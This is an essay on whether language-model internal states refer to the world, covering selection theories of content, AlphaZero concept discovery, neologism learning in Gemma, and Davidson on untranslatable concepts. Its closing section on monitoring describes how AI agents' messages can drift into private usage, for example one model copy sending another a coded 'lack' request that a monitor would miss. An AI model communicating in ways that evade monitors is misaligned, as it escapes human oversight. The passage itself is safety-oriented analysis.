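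If reference depends on history, two models with identical weights can differ in whether their states refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model that by chance starts with the same weights as a trained one, so it gives the same answers and responds the same way to every intervention. They argue that the untrained model's states are about nothing, because training never selected them and there is no basis for calling any of its answers mistakes. A downloaded copy's states can be about things, because its weights come from the original's training.

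Many people will find it hard to believe that one of two identical models has states about uranium and the other doesn't. We could avoid this by basing a model's functions on the tasks people now use it for. The accidental model would then have states about uranium as soon as chemistry students relied on it. That fits how engineers think about components, but it brings back the worry that the content comes from the users.

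On this account, the cameras and robot bodies that some people expect to solve the problem are neither necessary nor sufficient. They are unnecessary if text and the right training are enough. Adding images isn't sufficient because an image is only more input, and a model that learns only which captions go with which pictures can succeed without keeping track of anything else. In a system called SayCan, a language model broke requests down into steps for a robot to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so the model's states gained no new functions.

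Newer robots are better candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence, whose training combines images, language and the robot's own movements. Some of these robots' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. A robot that learned to handle fuel rods in this way could have states about uranium that depend much less on what people have written.

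### Uranium, or talk about uranium

Williams examines a different theory, in which a set of states represents part of the world because relations among the states match relations among the things they represent. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain become active when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The rat may use this arrangement as a map to find the shortest route to a goal.

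Researchers have found similar correspondences in language models. Terms for similar colours produce similar activations, and some directions in the activations follow the chronological order of historical events. Newman pointed out to Russell that the same structure can be found almost anywhere, so Williams requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. For this, the system's operations must at least use the relations among its states, which is also Mallory's condition.

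Williams finds some evidence that language models respond to relations among their vectors. Jack Merullo and colleagues extracted a vector that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. The vector tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37% of cases.

The system's success must also depend on how well the structures match. Distances in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. For a language model, it is hard to tell whether success depends on a match with the world or with text about the world. Suppose a model arranges its states for aluminium, iron, lead and uranium in order of density. This order matches both the metals themselves and what reference books say about them. Either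 match could explain why the model answers questions about density correctly.

To separate these structures, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads at first and most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. So we can't say which structure explains the model's success until we know what counts as success. Williams looks to the model's training to decide this, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do. In next-word training, each adjustment depends on which word actually came next. Preference training uses a different signal, which gives a reason to describe the task differently.

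The philosopher Quentin Ruyant holds that language models represent appropriate text rather than the world. This is a good description of a model trained only to predict words. If its training texts repeat that uranium glows green, the state that makes it write "green" is working as it should, so the state is about talk of uranium. Ruyant's view is less convincing when the model has also been trained on the preferences of judges who favor true answers. "Uranium doesn't glow" is then the appropriate thing to write because uranium doesn't glow. His view would still fit if the judges preferred whatever most people believe.

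A text-only model will repeat any mistake that all its sources make, but this doesn't support his view. A student who has only read about uranium will repeat it too, and we say that she is wrong about uranium. The important thing is the standard that makes the answer a mistake. The student's standard comes from her intention to talk about the metal, while the model's comes from its training, if the selection theory is right.

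Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that only referential grounding matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. In Cojocariu's view, training on language can give a model concepts about grounding without grounding the model, and no test conducted in language can distinguish a grounded system from one that has only mastered language.

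Cojocariu is right that tests of a model's answers can't settle what its states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière's accidental model would pass every test that the trained model passes, and they agree that the accidental model's states are about nothing. But on the selection theory, the evidence for a state's content comes from the model's training rather than its answers. Much of that evidence exists, including records of which answers the judges compared, whether they checked them, and how the weights changed as a result. Researchers could compare the model before and after its training for accuracy to decide whether the "uranium" state is about uranium. If that training had strengthened the state's influence on true answers about the metal and weakened its influence on answers that repeat the myth about the glow, they would have a reason to say that the state is about uranium. If the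 training had left the state unchanged, the better conclusion might be that it is still about what people write.

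## Concepts in a model for which people have no word

English has words for both things the "uranium" state might be about, the metal and talk about the metal. A model may also have states that no English word fits, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest at the end of their blog post. On their account, a state's content depends on what training selected it to track, and a model's training is very unlike a human life. The content of its states may therefore be "partly or fully alien", even though people wrote the training text.

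We said that the frog's state is about flies, but it may be about small, dark, moving, edible things, for which English has a phrase but no single word. Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a model uses distinctions that no human concept adequately matches. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign".

A distinction isn't foreign in this sense just because a language has no word for it. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can tell the two apart even though they call both "blue". A new concept isn't necessarily foreign either, since anyone who knows about women and fish can understand what a mermaid is. It also doesn't matter whether the model can name the state. The model that supplied an adjective without having "adjective" among its leading words was using a property that has a standard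 name in grammar.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, music that seems about to end but moves to an unexpected chord, an exception that changes how we read a law, and a late step that changes a program's result. We might label it "overturned expectations". But the feature might ignore most surprises and respond to a more specific pattern that these cases share and for which we have no concept. All their examples are hypothetical, and they don't claim to have found a xeno-representation in any model.

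### Finding a state without knowing what it is about

Their proposal for finding such a concept separates identifying a state from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a state when they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activation, and change it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say which distinction it represents. Someone who had never learned trigonometry could find the parts of the modular addition network that compute the answer, remove them, and see the predictions get worse, without being able to say what those parts represent.

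Pierucci and colleagues look for three signs that a state in a model is a xeno-representation. The state must appear reliably across a defined range of inputs, and changing it must affect the model's computation or behaviour. Attempts to interpret it must also give weak or inconsistent results while the state itself remains stable.

However, interpretations can also be inconsistent because of the choice of texts. Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to mean different things in different sets of texts, and random directions were just as misleading. A random direction is also easy to locate again, and a large enough push along it will usually change a model's output. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a candidate's effects with those of random directions and checking whether independent methods find the same state.

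These controls would eliminate many false candidates, but they can't distinguish a state that no human concept fits from one that nobody has understood yet. Our researcher without trigonometry would have listed the modular addition network's method as a xeno-representation, then removed it after learning trigonometry from a schoolbook.

Researchers mostly find familiar concepts in models. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that this is because the researchers' methods search for familiar concepts, and they compare the puzzle to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens. Probes and similar methods do have this bias, which weakens the evidence that models lack unfamiliar concepts but is not evidence that models have them.

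### Counting the distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. A layer's state at one moment is a list of activations, and they define a property as any set of such states. For example, the description "the refusal direction is above 3" picks out the set of all states that meet that condition. They compare the number of properties with the number of descriptions.

Every description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of characters. We can number all these strings, starting with the shortest and putting strings of the same length in alphabetical order. The properties they describe can therefore also be numbered. Mathematicians call such a collection countable.

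Now suppose the layer has infinitely many possible states. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can contain every property of those states. The table shows how such a list might begin, with "yes" where a state has the property.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Property 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Property 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
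| Property 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Read the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, which gives yes, no, yes, no, and reverse each answer. The result is a property that states 2 and 4 have and states 1 and 3 lack. It differs from property 1 on state 1, from property 2 on state 2, and so on down the whole list, so the list doesn't contain it. Since the list included every property with a finite description, this one has none. (The recipe itself looks like a finite description of the missing property. To avoid a contradiction, we have to fix a language that can't express which properties its own descriptions pick out.)

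The theorem is correct, but it applies to far more than language models. If a thermostat's needle can stop at any point on its dial, it has infinitely many positions, and some sets of those positions have no finite description. Nobody concludes from this that thermostats have concepts beyond our own. The same argument applies to the voltages in a human brain, so if it proved that models have foreign concepts, it would also prove that we do.

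Pierucci and colleagues accept that most sets of states are arbitrary and represent nothing. They count a state as a representation only if it systematically tracks some regularity and plays a part in the model's computation. Cantor's argument doesn't show whether any of the properties without descriptions meet this condition.

A real network also has finitely many states. If a layer produces 4,096 numbers and the computer stores each one in 16 bits, the layer has at most N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. There are then 2ᴺ properties, and each has a finite description, a list with a yes or a no for every state. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and argue instead that most properties have no description short enough for anyone to use. They are right, because there are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ strings of zeros and ones with fewer than N − 10 digits, so fewer than one property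 in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than the full list.

But every property that the model computes belongs to the small minority with much shorter descriptions. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each fits in a file of 16 gigabytes. That file, the code that runs the model and the position of any unit in a later layer together completely describe the set of states in our layer that make the unit active. This description takes roughly 128 billion bits, a tiny fraction of the length of a list of N answers. It would still be complete if activations could take infinitely many values, as long as the weights came from a finite file.

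Nobody would learn a concept by reading 16 gigabytes of weights. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that we already have the exact program a network runs and still don't consider ourselves to understand it. People can also have a concept without being able to describe it. Hampton's participants used everyday words they couldn't define, and we learn "game" from examples. Counting descriptions therefore doesn't measure what people can grasp. The count allows for many distinctions that nobody has described, but only experiments could show that a model uses one that people can't understand.

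### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The best evidence so far comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond strongly to the program's internal representations.

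Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players didn't already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and one it rated lower, and recorded the network's activations along both. They then searched for a vector *v* such that

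v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activation in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ the activation in the other. Such a vector may represent something that AlphaZero was trying to increase. With the sign reversed, it may represent something AlphaZero was trying to avoid. The researchers also favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to keep out irrelevant information. To find advanced ideas, they used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

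Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or fitted only a single position, so the researchers applied two tests. First, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it. They used only versions that had chosen AlphaZero's move in fewer than a fifth of such positions before the teaching, and this requirement eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Then they tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from activation patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and again from activation patterns in human games. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently give the better reconstruction.

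Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles. The researchers didn't tell them what the concepts were, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
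|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Each player worked on three or four concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's position so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't obvious what this position has in common with another that illustrates the same concept.

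Four players are a very small sample, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this possible but less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. They did make the comparison for the computer students, which learned considerably more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

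### Was the concept ever out of reach?

A concept that a grandmaster can pick up from four examples was missing from human chess but within human reach. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concepts lie "at the frontier of human understanding". The definition of a xeno-representation leaves unclear whether it is a distinction for which people have no concept yet or one they could never acquire. AlphaZero probably had some of the first kind, and a few chess lessons turned them into ordinary concepts. Nothing that people have successfully learned can be an example of the second kind.

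An unsuccessful lesson might show that people can't learn a concept. The method kept only concepts that another network could learn, and the grandmasters didn't improve on five of them. But four puzzles before the lesson and about four after it are far too few to show that people can't learn a concept, especially since the players had limited time.

Even a player who finds AlphaZero's move in two new positions may have formed a different concept that leads to the same moves, just as quus gives the same results as addition for small numbers. We can be more confident that the players learned something useful than that they learned AlphaZero's concept.

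### New words for a model's concepts

Chess players learn from examples, but researchers usually also want to discuss a concept. Hewitt and colleagues propose that researchers coin new words for what they find in models. If they call an internal state "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it matches human sentiment, whereas an unfamiliar name reminds them to check. McDermott recommended arbitrary names for symbols in rule-based programs for much the same reason.

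Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word with its own vector to Gemma's vocabulary and used the word in prompts. They then trained only that vector until the word made Gemma favour answers they had chosen over answers they had rejected.

The researchers used the method to teach Gemma new words for two human concepts, one concerning length and the other variety. In their tests, Gemma never kept within the requested length range when asked for long answers in ordinary English, but it stayed within the range much more often when the new word for length replaced "ensure" in the request. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7. It had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number in 100 guesses, while random guessing has a 69% chance in ten guesses. Gemma's guesses became far more varied when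 the prompt included the new word for variety.

The researchers meant a third word to capture one of Gemma's own concepts. Gemma scored its own answers for quality, and they trained the word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they put "extremely" before the word in a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for the opposite, it refused on the grounds that the ingredients might be hazardous. On average, Gemma scored answers of the first kind 3.8 out of 5 and answers of the second kind 3.2.

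The researchers learned something from this about what Gemma rates highly, but they could report it in ordinary English. Gemma's concept of a good answer differs from ours, and we don't know its exact boundaries, but nothing in the experiment suggests that we couldn't describe it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a long description, and they argue for new words on practical grounds. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat".

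*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes training a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence. When asked for synonyms of the word, Gemma included "lack" in its list. The paper uses the term "machine-only synonym" for a word that a model gives as a synonym and that has the relevant effect on the model, although people see little connection. In this case, the concept of a short answer is ordinary, and only its link with "lack" is unfamiliar.

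### Whether we could recognise an untranslatable concept

One philosophical argument implies that nobody could recognise a completely foreign concept. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that different people or cultures organise their experience through different systems of concepts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified such a system with a set of languages that translate into one another. People with a different system would then speak a language that we can't translate into ours.

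Suppose we meet creatures whose sounds we can't translate at all. To show that the sounds are a language, we would have to show that the creatures use them to make claims or ask questions, and it is hard to see how we could do this without interpreting some of them. Now suppose we can translate most of a language but not all. To interpret any speaker, we have to assume that most of her beliefs are true, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If her word for vehicles doesn't seem to cover ferries, she may have a different concept, or she may have a false belief about ferries. Either way, we can describe her use of the word in English, and Davidson saw no clear way to decide between the two explanations.

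Davidson also observed that writers who describe untranslatable ways of thinking do so in their own language. Similarly, we could describe the feature for overturned expectations in our own language, and we understood it well enough to list things that would activate it.

It is hard to show that a state in a language model represents anything. Pierucci and colleagues count a state as a representation only if it tracks a regularity. If researchers can say what the regularity is, they have interpreted the state. Otherwise, the state may represent nothing and only be a link in a chain of causes, like the fuse of a headlight.

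Researchers could escape this dilemma by showing that a regularity exists without being able to state it. They could train a second network to predict which inputs activate the state, then test it on unfamiliar kinds of input. If its predictions were accurate there too, the state would be following some pattern, even if no person could say which. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which register chemicals through an array of sensors. A network trained on the sensors' signals may usefully distinguish substances that smell the same to us, and we could check those distinctions in a laboratory.

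*Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009) rejects Davidson's assumptions that a conceptual scheme must be a language made up of sentences and that schemes must differ over which sentences are true. It argues that without these assumptions, he can't use one of his two main arguments, that we could never verify the existence of an alternative scheme. This reply suits neural networks well, since a direction in activation space is not a sentence. Goldberg's *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth* (2012) objects that Davidson's own argument in effect treats the principle of charity as part of a conceptual scheme.

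Thomas Nagel's reply is simpler. If everyone had a permanent mental age of nine, nobody could understand the theory of relativity, and no translation would help, but these people would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing they couldn't conceive of. We may be in the same position relative to some other mind. The selection theory of content also allows for this, since it doesn't require that anyone be able to translate a state's content. Davidson's argument is therefore more convincing about the limits of what we could recognise than about the limits of what exists.

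### What monitoring can look for

Pierucci and colleagues are mainly concerned about safety. People who test models look for things they can specify in advance, such as deception, power-seeking and flattery. If a model's actions depended on a distinction outside these categories, the tests might miss it. Pierucci and colleagues would keep the familiar categories but also have researchers look for stable internal states that predict a model's actions, whether or not anyone can name them.

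That advice is sound even if xeno-representations don't exist. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which artificial agents started with human language and then trained on a task that didn't reward them for using it properly. Their messages drifted from ordinary usage but remained useful to the agents. Similarly, one copy of Gemma might send another a request for a "lack" answer. A monitor that searches for requests about length would probably miss the message, even though every reader has the concept behind it.
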